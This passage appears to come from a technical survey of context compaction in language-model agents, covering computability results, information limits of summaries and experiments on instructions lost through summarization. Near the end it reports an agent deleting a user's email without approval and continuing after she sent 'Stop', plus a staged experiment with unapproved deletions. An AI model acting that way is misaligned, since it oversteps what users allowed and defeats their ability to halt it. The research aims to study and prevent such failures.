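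Lewandowski and colleagues did the same in 2026 with Llama-4 and a slightly smaller set of 1,857 rules. They then repeated it with networks whose parameters were still random. These networks can't follow a prompt, so they trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate the rules' symbols into inputs that produced the right outputs. This worked for several kinds of network above a minimum size, which depended on the architecture. They conclude that training makes a language model's computing power easier to use but isn't the source of that power. They call this ease of use programmability.

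The result for random networks also shows how little these proofs require of the model. It only has to look up a pair of symbols in a finite table, while the loop provides the unlimited string and determines where the model reads and where its output goes. Schuurmans and colleagues describe their model as "unaided", whereas Cui and colleagues count the same result as a change to the context manager. The second description seems more accurate, because the same model would be a finite automaton again under the usual procedure for long outputs, which drops the oldest tokens and predicts the next one from the rest.

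Producing two tokens per step doesn't require a different kind of model either. Cui and colleagues sketch a context manager that calls the model for two ordinary next-token predictions on the same pair of symbols, with a different control token in front each time, and appends both results.

### Read-write memory

Schuurmans (2023) took an earlier route to Turing-completeness in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. He connected Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, to a memory whose entries each have a name and a value. One entry holds the next prompt, another holds the position of the head, and the rest hold the tape.

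Each of the 15 states of $U_{15,2}$ has its own prompt. The harness fetches the prompt for the current state, inserts the symbol at the head's position and calls the model. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, the model has to produce a short text that assigns 0 to the current cell, adds 1 to the position and selects the prompt for state B. The harness then makes these changes in the memory and starts again. Two symbols and 15 states make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so there were 29 to check, and the model got all of them right.

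To make sure the universality didn't come from the harness, Schuurmans restricted the code between the model and the memory to operations that a finite automaton could perform, such as finding a pattern in a text. The 2024 paper, of which he is the first author, nevertheless criticizes the earlier result for letting these parsers do some of the computation. The criticism seems fair, because the head's position can become an arbitrarily large number, and Python stores this number and adds to it, while the model receives only the symbol at that position.

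The table orders the context managers by what a model can compute with them. The row for the append-only loop follows from the loop's fixed window, and the other rows are based on Cui and colleagues' work.

| Context manager | Storage between calls | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only, stops when the window is full | The window | Finitely many inputs |
| Summary replaces the window's contents | The window | At most a finite automaton |
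| Queue, one new token per step | A string as long as the input | Exactly a linear-space machine |
| Queue, up to two new tokens per step | A string that can grow | Turing machine |
| Read-write memory | Unlimited memory | Turing machine |

### What a summary adds: more time in the same space

A summarizing system has a fixed amount of space but can run indefinitely. This is a large advantage over an append-only loop, in which every reasoning step permanently takes up space.

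Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, work out how large the advantage is. Their model reasons for a while, writes a summary, and then continues from the summary alone. They prove that a transformer working this way can simulate any Turing machine whose tape use stays below a limit chosen in advance. Each summary records the full tape, the state and the position of the head. The model then writes one token for each step of the machine, and writes a new summary once these tokens are about as long as the last one. Summarizing more often would use most of the tokens to copy the tape, while summarizing less often would make the context much longer than the tape.

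For an input of length $n$ on which the machine takes $t$ steps and uses $s$ cells of tape, including those that hold the input, the requirements are:

| | Longest context | Tokens generated in total |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only loop | proportional to $t + n$ | proportional to $t + n$ |
| With summaries | proportional to $s$ | proportional to $t + n$ |

A computation that takes ten million steps and uses 1,000 cells would need a context of at least ten million tokens in an append-only loop. With summaries, it would need only a few thousand. The gap can be far wider, because a machine with 1,000 binary cells can run for more than $2^{1{,}000}$ steps before it has to repeat a configuration.

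This result is consistent with the proof that a summarizing system is only a finite automaton. Brösamle and Eckstein choose the transformer to suit the space limit, and its depth and width grow with the logarithm of that limit, so their result describes a family of transformers rather than one fixed model. A fixed model that compacts its context is still a finite automaton, but it only has to fit a computation's current working state in the window, rather than the whole record.

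They also tested this on Sudoku by training small transformers to imitate a program that fills in a number, follows the consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The models wrote 512 tokens between summaries, and each summary contained the solver's exact state. One model, trained only on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens each. If one wrong token is enough to spoil a solution, the model must have made fewer than one error in ten million tokens.

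Models in an append-only loop did worse than models of the same size that used summaries. Six layers were about enough for the models with summaries. Without summaries, six-layer models did badly on long puzzles when the training set included solutions of up to 16,384 tokens, even on puzzles with solutions much shorter than that. Adding two layers fixed this, but doubling the numerical precision made almost no difference.

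Sudoku suits this method unusually well. The solver's state has the same format and size in every puzzle, however long the search runs. A coding agent has no fixed format for its summaries, and the information it needs may grow as it works.

### Erasing finished reasoning

A system can also save space by deleting parts of its reasoning and keeping the rest word for word. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, train a model to mark the beginning of a subproblem, the beginning of its answer and the end of the answer with three special tokens. As soon as the model generates the last of these, a fixed rule deletes the reasoning and the markers. If $K$ is the earlier context, $R$ the reasoning and $A$ the answer, the rule is

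$$K\,R\,A \;\Rightarrow\; K\,A.$$

Subproblems can contain further subproblems, much as one function in a program can call another and discard its working memory afterwards. The answer to a subproblem can also open a new one. The old reasoning then disappears, and the model continues from a rewritten statement of the problem, which works much like a summary.

Yang and colleagues tested this on logical formulas, where the model has to decide whether a statement about "all" and "some" values of its variables is true. A solver that tries the values one after another can take exponentially many steps, but it needs to keep only the branch it is working on. With ten variables, the deletion rule cut the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. Models with the rule solved all the test problems of this size. Models with ordinary chain-of-thought, which keep every step of their reasoning, solved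 73 percent, compared with 66 percent for the baseline. On Einstein's puzzle, a logic puzzle about five houses and their inhabitants, a model with only 25 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens reached 97 percent.

Yang and colleagues prove that their system, like the one with summaries, can simulate a Turing machine with a context proportional to the space the machine uses. Suppose that the context may grow only polynomially with the input length $n$, for example as $n^2$ or $n^3$. An append-only loop then has room for only polynomially many steps, so it can solve only problems in the class P. A loop that deletes can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P. Yang and colleagues describe their transformer as having a fixed size, but Brösamle and Eckstein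 point out that its numerical precision has to grow with the logarithm of the space, so this is another scaling-family result.

### A single transformer with unlimited context

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an append-only loop with fixed parameters and precision isn't Turing-complete, even if its context can grow without limit. In a very long context, rounding makes the numbers that encode each token's position repeat, and some of the weights by which the transformer relates tokens to each other round to zero. The model then can't distinguish between all the possible lengths of a repetitive input. The sum $1 + 1 + \dots + 1$ has a different value for every length, so no such model can always calculate it.

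Unlimited precision helps less than one would expect. In a transformer with $L$ layers and a context of $n$ tokens, changing one earlier token changes the final output by at most a constant times

$$\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

which approaches zero as the context grows. If a single digit decides between two answers, the model's preference for the right one must eventually become smaller than any fixed margin. Whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete without such a margin, or the other conditions that Qiao and colleagues impose, remains open.

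They then prove that an agent is Turing-complete even with limited precision. Their agent has a memory, simple tools for reading and writing, and two transformers, one to decide whether to continue and another to carry out the next step. A single model can do both with suitable prompts. Each cycle performs one step of a Turing machine. They require the tools to run in linear time, which is enough for the tools to compute the whole step themselves, but in their construction the transformer supplies the machine's rules.

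In an accompanying experiment, three models evaluated arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. Each model worked either in a single response or as an agent that, in each call, chose one operation, calculated it and had the harness write the result into the expression. At 30 operators, the agents were 23, 18 and 35 percentage points more accurate than the single responses. On short expressions, the agents were sometimes no more accurate, or were less accurate, because a mistake in any call was enough to make the answer wrong.

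These expressions fit easily in the models' windows, so the improvement isn't evidence of greater computing power in the sense used in the proofs. The agents also made many more calls to the model. For GLM-4.5-Air, math errors fell from 341 to 126 over the 1,300 expressions, while format or length failures rose from 11 to 90. The loop made long calculations more reliable, probably because each call had only a small, clearly defined job.

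### Tools make universality cheap

If the context manager can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the model is. Cui and colleagues make this point, and it applies to practically every coding agent. They mention the compaction commands of Gemini CLI, Codex and Claude Code as examples of summarizing managers, but all three can also run programs and write files. The proof that a summarizing system is no more than a finite automaton therefore applies to these agents only if nothing but the summary passes from one context to the next.

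To get informative results, Cui and colleagues allow only simple managers, which can store strings in structures such as queues, keep a constant amount of other information and make small, fixed changes. Other limits are possible, but without any, a proof that an agent is Turing-complete may show only that the language its manager is written in, such as Python, is Turing-complete.

### Real computers are finite too

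A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking, it is also a finite automaton. Since nobody can build a Turing machine, distinguishing one from a summarizing harness might seem pointless.

The distinction still matters when a task needs more memory. Schuurmans's memory and the queue can both grow while the model stays the same, just as a laptop's owner can attach another disk without changing the processor or the program. In a summarizing system, the storage is the context window, which is part of the model, so past a certain point the only way to get more is to use a different model. The theoretical limit is a poor guide to which tasks will fail today, but it identifies the part of the system that has to grow.

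### Being able to compute something is not the same as learning it

All of these proofs show that suitable parameters or prompts exist, but not that training will find them. For example, Brösamle and Eckstein prove that transformers can recognize regular languages, but note that they are hard to train to simulate finite automata. Schuurmans found that not every model could run his prompts. Even Flan-U-PaLM was unreliable on "if, then, else" instructions, so he had to rewrite all such instructions without the "else".

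Lewandowski and colleagues go further, arguing that since a language model is a universal computer, its failures at planning or logical reasoning can't be due to a computational limit and must be failures to find the right prompt. This is true in the sense that some prompt would work, given an unlimited string and their decoding procedure. But they acknowledge that the prompt might be long and have little recognizable structure, and finding it could be harder than solving the original problem.

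A universal machine also needs someone to write its program. When gemini-1.5-pro-001 simulates $U_{15,2}$, the algorithm is on the tape, and the model applies 2,027 rules without needing information about the algorithm's purpose. An agent repairing a bug isn't given a program, so it has to work out the procedure as well as carry it out, and its summaries have to preserve whatever it needs to finish.

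## How much a summary can preserve

A summary loses nothing that matters if the model's later output has the same probabilities as it would have had with the full history. Let $h$ be the part of the history that the harness replaces, $s$ the summary and $r$ the recent text that it keeps word for word. Let $u$ be whatever enters the context afterwards, such as a user's message, a tool result or the model's own output. Compaction leaves the model's predictions unchanged if

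$$p_\theta(y \mid h\,r\,u) = p_\theta(y \mid s\,r\,u)$$

for every next token $y$ and every continuation $u$. By the chain rule, an agent that met this condition would produce any given text with the same probability as an append-only loop.

Histories with the same summary $s$ and recent text $r$ have the same effect on later predictions, so the condition can hold only if every difference between histories that would change a prediction is preserved in $s$ or $r$. Statisticians call a summary that keeps all such differences a sufficient statistic. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) uses the term "predictive sufficiency" when the target is the next token. The paper is about a network's internal representations, but the definition applies equally to a written summary.

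Sufficiency alone doesn't guarantee that the two sides are equal, because the model also has to respond to the summary as it would have responded to the history. A summary could contain every relevant fact and still lead to different output if it were written in a language that the model handles badly.

### A summary that works and one that doesn't

In an example from Chedid, someone secretly picks one of two sources with equal probability. One source produces the letter A 80 percent of the time and B otherwise, and the other does the reverse. After AAB, the next letter is A with probability 0.68. This probability depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs, so the summary "one more A than B" gives the same prediction as the full sequence AAB, ABA or BAA.

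A summary that records only how many As are directly followed by another A isn't sufficient for predicting the next letter. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* illustrates this with a textbook example about coin flips. The count is 0 for both BBBB and ABAB, but the probability that the next letter is A is 0.20 after BBBB and 0.50 after ABAB.

Even the summary "one more A than B" is sufficient only for predicting more letters. If a user asks which letter came second, the answer is A for AAB and B for ABA, but both sequences have the same summary.

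*Computational Mechanics*, a paper on the theory of prediction, defines this stricter standard exactly by grouping two histories together only if they give the same probabilities for all possible futures. One can build these groups by starting with histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then splitting them by the next two symbols, the next three, and so on. According to *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007), the final groups form the unique minimal sufficient statistic, meaning that no smaller summary predicts as well as the whole past.

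A user of a chat program can ask about any detail of the conversation, so nearly every difference between two histories changes the probability of some possible continuation. A summary that predicted every continuation as well as the full history does would have to be about as long as a lossless compression of that history. Any shorter summary omits details that affect some continuations, so how well it works depends on which ones occur.

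### Measuring the difference in real agents

The usual measure of how far one probability distribution $Q$ is from another distribution $P$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right],$$

which is zero only when the two are identical. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SuffiCE*, estimate it for compaction by delaying the switch to the summary. The model writes the summary, but the agent takes three more actions with the full history. The researchers then calculate how probable the same actions would have been with the summary in its place. They use the result as a reward in training, together with a penalty for summaries of more than 512 tokens, because copying out the whole history would otherwise earn a perfect score.

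*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) measures the divergence in the opposite direction. The agent continues from the summary and its latest step, and each token it generates is scored by how probable it would have been with the full history. This divergence is large when the agent does things it would otherwise have avoided, such as running a search that has already failed, while the previous measure is large when the agent stops doing things it would otherwise have done.

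Xue and colleagues also looked at which words survive in summaries. Their agent, a small Qwen model, ran experiments in a text-based simulation of a science laboratory. Before training, its summaries contained 2.6 percent of the three-word sequences in the text they replaced, but 28.6 percent of the sequences that the agent's later actions reused. The model was clearly favoring useful material, though it left out most of it. After training, the summaries were about twice as long and contained 76.9 percent of the reused sequences. The agent must have found the remaining reused sequences somewhere else, perhaps in the task description or a new observation, so leaving a sequence out of a summary doesn't necessarily make it unavailable.

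Before any extra training, the Qwen3.5-4B model in Jiang and colleagues' study answered 49.2 percent of difficult search questions with a window of 128,000 tokens and no compaction. With a window of 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions, it answered 40.7 percent. On software repairs, the figures were 49.8 and 45.8 percent. Larger models may write better summaries than this small one.

### When different output is better

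A summary that exactly reproduced the model's behavior on the full history would also reproduce the effects of context rot, so an exact match isn't always desirable. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) adds that a language model may act differently on two histories that contain the same evidence, perhaps because their order or wording differs. To match the model's behavior exactly, a summary would have to preserve those differences too, although a good decision doesn't depend on them.

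A formula that Chedid applies to next-token prediction separates the two effects. Let $p^*$ be the ideal prediction from the full history $H$, $p^S$ the best possible prediction from the summary $S$, and $\hat p$ the prediction that the model actually makes from it. For the next token $Y$, the model's average excess error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p^* \,\|\, \hat p)\big] = \underbrace{I(Y; H \mid S)}_{\text{information lost}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(p^S \,\|\, \hat p)\big]}_{\text{poor use of what remains}}.$$

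The first term measures how much the history would improve predictions made from the summary. Suppose two equally likely histories have the same summary, and a certain word comes next with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The best prediction from the summary is 0.5, which loses an average of 0.53 bits compared with predicting from the full history. If the model predicts 0.6 instead, it loses another 0.03 bits, and a better model working from the same summary could remove only that additional loss.

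The first term is zero when the context holds the full history. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that summarizing can't add information about the state of the task, so compaction can only increase this term. Compaction can shrink the second term, because a shorter context suffers less from context rot. A summary improves the agent's work when it reduces the second term by more than it increases the first.

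Experiments that replaced an agent's history with a summary have had mixed results. Lidayan (2025), in *ABBEL*, tested frontier models in five domains and found that agents working from summaries did worse than agents with the full context, often because a summary omitted something or updated it wrongly. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, searched for short Python programs that update a compact record after every step, and gave the agent this record in place of the history. In two text-based simulations, one of household chores and one of science experiments, the records cut the agent's input by up to 71 and 57 percent respectively. The success rate rose by 1.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. These simulations produce very regular text, so a program can extract the important facts more easily than from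 an ordinary coding session.

Chittepu and colleagues judge a record by the agent's success and not by whether its actions stay the same. If $J_{\text{full}}$ and $J_s$ are the success rates with the full history and with the compact record, and $B$ is the total difference in the agent's action probabilities over a task, then

$$J_{\text{full}} - J_s \;\le\; |J_{\text{full}} - J_s| \;\le\; B.$$

Keeping $B$ small guarantees a similar success rate, but an agent can also succeed by a different route. So if we require only that the success rate doesn't fall, the record can be at least as short, and it can also make the agent better.

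### Keeping items or writing a message

Tirmazi and colleagues study which questions someone could answer from a compacted context, rather than the model's probabilities. They treat the history as a set of items, such as error messages, file names and decisions, and describe compaction as a game against an adversary who supplies the history and the question.

In the selection game, the compaction procedure receives the items and keeps some of them, up to a fixed total size. A question arrives only afterward, and it must be answered from the items that remain. Deleting old tool output is an example of this kind of compaction.

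In the generation game, the procedure can write any message that fits within the size limit. A second procedure, the interpreter, receives the message and the question and produces the answer. When an agent summarizes its own context, the same model writes the message and later interprets it.

Writing a message can be much more economical than keeping items. Suppose there are $n$ possible items, each of which takes $\log_2 n$ bits to name, and the question is which of them occurred in the history. A written message can use one bit per possible item, 1 for "occurred" and 0 for "didn't", for a total of $n$ bits. A selector can convey information only through its choice of which items to keep. There are $2^n$ possible histories and exactly $2^n$ sets of items to keep, so a selector that never makes a mistake has to use every set for some history, including the set of all $n$ items. That one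 takes up

$$n \log_2 n \text{ bits}.$$

With 1,024 possible items, the written message needs 1,024 bits, while the selector needs room for 10,240 bits. The ratio between the two grows with the logarithm of the number of possible items. Tirmazi and colleagues prove this gap only for this kind of question. How large it can be for other kinds remains an open problem.

### A summary as a one-way message

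Computer scientists have long studied a similar problem with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has some data, and Bob has a question about it. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing the question, and Bob has to answer from the message. The one-way communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a chosen limit.

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest adequate summary in the generation game is exactly as long as this message. The proof consists mostly of renaming. Alice's method for writing the message is a summarizer, and Bob's method for answering is an interpreter. Conversely, any summarizer and interpreter give Alice and Bob a method. Lengths and errors are the same in both directions, so the shortest summary and the shortest message have the same length.

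The value of the theorem is that existing results about Alice and Bob now apply to compaction. Say an agent has listed the software packages that a project depends on, and after compaction the user asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. The user's list could contain just one package, and it could be any package, so the summary has to determine the project's list completely. For $N$ dependencies out of $U$ possible packages, this takes at least

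$$N \log_2 \frac{U}{N} \text{ bits}.$$

With 1,000 dependencies and 64-bit package names, that is about 54,000 bits, compared with 64,000 for the uncompressed list and a limit of about 50,000 for a 3,000-token summary. No improvement in the model can get around this lower bound. The theorem also does not guarantee that any language model can write or use a summary that could exist in principle.

### Bloom filters

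A summary can be much shorter if some mistakes are acceptable. A Bloom filter, for example, is a compact record of a set, used to check whether an item belongs to it. The filter starts as a row of zeros. For each item in the set, a fixed formula calculates several positions in the row, and the bits there are changed to 1. To check an item, one calculates its positions with the same formula. If any of them contains a 0, the item was definitely not in the set, and if all of them contain a 1, it probably was, although other items may have set those bits.

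A Bloom filter therefore never misses a member but sometimes accepts a non-member. With $B$ bits for $N$ items and the best number of positions per item, the rate of these false positives is about

$$e^{-(\ln 2)^2 B/N}.$$

A Bloom filter that uses ten bits per item wrongly identifies 0.8 percent of non-members as members, however long the items are. For 15,000 web addresses, the filter would take up 150,000 bits, or about 19 kilobytes. In the worst case, any method that never misses a member needs at least about 70 percent of that space to achieve the same error rate, so a Bloom filter is a good benchmark for compaction.

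It wouldn't be enough for the agent with the list of dependencies, though. If the user's list contained 1,000 packages that the project didn't use, a false-positive rate of 0.8 percent would almost always produce at least one false alarm.

### Testing Anthropic's compaction endpoint

Tirmazi and colleagues applied this measure to Anthropic's compaction endpoint, running Claude Opus 4.8. The endpoint summarizes a conversation once it passes a set length. They placed 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, in the model's context. The addresses came from a public collection that includes many malicious sites. In the summary instructions, they told the model that the summary would be used only to answer whether particular addresses were on the list, and that it could take any form.

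After compaction, they asked 200 questions, each in a separate request with only the summary in the context. Half were about addresses on the list and half about other addresses from the same collection. They did this three times with different addresses. As a control, they also asked the questions with the full list in the context.

| Run | Size of summary or list | Listed addresses rejected | Unlisted addresses accepted | Total error |
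|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, first run | 14,300 bits | 97% | 4% | 50.5% |
| Summary, second run | 13,600 bits | 79% | 28% | 53.5% |
| Summary, third run | 14,800 bits | 63% | 48% | 55.5% |
| Full list, no compaction | 7,280,000 bits | 4% | 0% | 2% |

Always answering "no" would give an error rate of 50 percent, so the summaries did not help. Guessing on 200 questions would be expected to produce similarly small differences from 50 percent. A Bloom filter of the same size would have been wrong on about a third of the questions, and the theoretical minimum is about a quarter.

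The control shows that the model could answer the questions when it had the list, so the loss happened during compaction. In its summaries, the model described the list in general terms, mentioning fake PayPal pages, malware at numeric addresses and sites about hockey in Quebec, and wrote that exact recall was impossible. Two summaries also included a strategy of accepting addresses that fit the description, but the unlisted addresses came from the same collection and fit it equally well. The summaries were still quite good descriptions of what sort of list it was.

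Comparing at equal size favors the endpoint in one respect, because its summaries were only about 1,800 characters long although the instructions set no limit on length. A Bloom filter with ten bits per address would have been ten times as long, still only a fiftieth of the size of the list, and would have answered more than 99 percent of the questions correctly. But the comparison is also harsh, because building a Bloom filter means calculating positions for 15,000 addresses, a job better suited to a program than to a model writing prose. It is also unknown whether a language model could reliably use a filter that someone else had placed in its context. Tirmazi and colleagues stress that they tested one service with one model on one kind of question, and that other models or instructions might do better.

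### What the theory leaves out

The theorem covers a single compaction. Lower bounds for one compaction also apply to a series of them, since each later summary can only lose more information. How quickly the errors grow with each compaction is an open problem.

It holds both for the worst question and for the average over questions whose probabilities are known in advance. The discouraging result about dependencies is a worst-case result. If users nearly always ask about the latest test failure, a summary of a few lines may be adequate on average, even if it would do badly on a question about the second of 15,000 addresses.

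In both versions, the question can't depend on what the summary contains. That condition fits an agent poorly, because an agent works out its next step from the summary. If the summary wrongly lists all the tests as passed, the agent has no reason to look for the failures, because the summary lacks the information that would have prompted the question. Tirmazi and colleagues leave this case open too.

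Finally, the interpreter has only the summary and the question, but an agent with tools can often rerun the test or reopen the file. In the two-person version, this corresponds to letting Bob reply. If Bob could send Alice the name of one package, she could answer with a single bit, and the initial message would not need to include the list.

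## How instructions disappear over repeated compactions

An agent can reopen a file that its summary leaves out, but a user's instruction often exists only in the conversation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, said an agent had deleted her email because it lost such an instruction. In her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest what to archive or delete in another inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent started deleting messages in bulk. She sent "Stop don't do anything" from her phone. The agent kept deleting messages until she ran to the computer and ended the processes.

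Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This is plausible, but it is her own explanation, and other things may have contributed. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she added this inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. Losing the original instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after new messages telling it to stop. In a loop like the one in Codex, the harness takes a new user message only after the model stops calling tools, and something similar may have happened here.

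Afterwards the agent admitted that it had violated her instruction. This is weak evidence about what its context contained during the deletions, because the model generated the admission from a different context. The extent of the damage is also unclear. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them.

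### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar situation under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with Pi's summary prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. The mailbox held 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens. The user asked the agent to go through all of them and suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool had no approval step, so this instruction was the only safeguard against unapproved deletions.

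When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary, and a scripted user sent "Keep going" or a similar phrase. The scripted user never approved a deletion. The researchers ran the agent up to its first compaction 20 times, then continued from each summary once with each of five phrases, for a total of 100 sessions.

None of the sessions contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary lacked the instruction. One of those summaries also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions, and the agent deleted ten. The researchers then repeated all 100 continuations from the same summaries, restating the instruction in the first new message. This time 13 contained a deletion.

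Five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction, and those five account for 25 sessions. Deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 sessions (37 percent) whose summaries lacked the instruction. These percentages are rough because they rest on only 20 summaries. The deletion rate of zero before compaction also comes from 20 runs, when the agent was still working through the mailbox for the first time. An append-only run couldn't have served as a control for the whole task because the mailbox was larger than the model's context window.

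### How often one summary keeps an instruction

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPACT. It covers what they call side constraints, instructions about how to do a task that don't change its goal. They wrote 15, such as showing a draft before sending anything, staying out of a confidential folder, searching the web before every answer and using metric units.

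Each test adds one instruction, introduced by "For the rest of this session", to the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. A compactor shortens the history, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the result still contains the instruction. A human checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with all of them. Each of the three scenarios has 50 histories, and most compactors were tested 750 times per scenario. The table shows the share of instructions that survived for some of the compactors.

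| Compactor | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average over all compactors and scenarios was 17 percent, but results varied widely. Two compactors don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. The open-weight models that do write summaries averaged 9 percent, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50 percent, even though its histories were more than twice as long. Pi's advantage in tool use and research probably comes from its prompt, which has a heading for constraints and preferences.

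The chat results are the least realistic. Wang and colleagues assembled each chat history from about 128 separate conversations, so it was somewhat reasonable for a summarizer to treat an instruction from the first one as expired. Each research history was a single continuous session, and gpt-oss-120b still lost at least four out of five instructions there.

Summaries run to a few hundred tokens and hardly grow with the history, so a longer history leaves less room for each instruction. With 10,000 tokens of tool use, the best retention rate was about 90 percent. In the 100,000-token tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt kept 36 percent of instructions from the first message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the request to summarize, which comes at the end. When they halved the length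 of the histories, retention rose to 59 percent for the first message but only to 81 percent for the last. Users tend to state their ground rules at the start, where retention was lowest.

Emphasizing or repeating an instruction helps somewhat. Adding "This is an important constraint" usually raised retention, and repeating the instruction in more messages helped until about the thirtieth repetition. Asking the model in the summary prompt to preserve every session-level instruction raised retention in chat from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for a Qwen model.

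Keeping instructions in a separate list worked much better. Wang and colleagues propose having a small model read each user message as it arrives and extract any lasting instruction. The harness stores these in a list outside the conversation and attaches the list to every summary. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the instructions, depending on the scenario. Since code copies it from one context to the next, further compactions shouldn't remove instructions from it, although the tests covered only one compaction. The extractor only adds to the list, so an instruction that the user later withdraws would stay there alongside its replacement.

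### Three rules and thirty compactions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tracks whether instructions survive long runs with many compactions. It tests four models in OpenCode on three benchmarks: replicating machine-learning papers, rebuilding command-line programs and training small language models. It also varies the compaction threshold and compares ordinary self-summarization with four alternatives. The threshold had no measurable effect on task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but those scores don't show whether an agent's context still contains its rules.

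The evidence about rules comes from ProgramBench, the benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and an executable copy. The first user message sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. After a compaction, these rules remain in the context only if the summary states them. The summary prompt includes an instruction to state constraints that should persist.

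Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each summary in isolation and judged which rules it contained. One of the researchers labeled 110 summaries without seeing the model's judgments. In most of their disagreements, the model had counted a rule as present and the researcher had counted it as missing, so the true losses may be slightly larger than reported.

On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every rule had a two-thirds chance of surviving each compaction.

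| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share of rules still stated | Share predicted at two thirds per compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 67% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | 0.0005% |

The prediction for the tenth compaction is $(2/3)^{10} \approx 0.017$, about a twentieth of the observed share. If we compare the first summary with the tenth, the average survival rate over the nine compactions between them is

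$$\left(\frac{0.357}{0.693}\right)^{1/9} \approx 0.93.$$

The first compaction removed nearly a third of the rules, and each of the next nine removed about 7 percent of those remaining.

Some rules must therefore be much more durable than others. When survival rates differ, the fragile rules disappear early and the durable ones make up more and more of what remains. Suppose that half of the rules survive each compaction with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.38. The average is again about two thirds, but after ten compactions the expected share is

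$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95^{10}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.38^{10}) \approx 0.30,$$

which is close to the observed 36 percent.

A rule that has made it into one summary may be easier to keep the next time, whatever its content, because it is now a short line under a heading for instructions and the model can copy it. The number of rules lost also depends heavily on the summarizing model. Over all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Opus never omitted all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 80 percent of its summaries.

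At the lowest threshold, Opus compacted about five times per run, and the two GPT models compacted 15 and 28 times. The table's later rows therefore describe mostly GPT models, and part of the apparent loss between the first and tenth compactions comes from Opus runs ending. The rules may have disappeared more slowly within a single run than they do across the table's rows.

A test with only one summarizing model avoids that problem. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took 20 real agent configurations and compacted them repeatedly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the prompt from Claude Code's compact command. After one round 53 percent of the safety rules remained, and after five rounds 10 percent did. Each later round kept on average about 66 percent of the rules that were left. Here too the first compaction caused the largest loss,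 but the later losses were far heavier than in ProgramBench.

The danger to Claude Code users is probably smaller than this result suggests, because the harness reloads their CLAUDE.md files from disk after each compaction. Zerhoudi and colleagues also tried sorting the text by type before compacting it, to keep safety rules intact while shortening or deleting logs of past events. With this method, 96 percent of the rules remained after five compactions.

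### Why a lost rule stays lost

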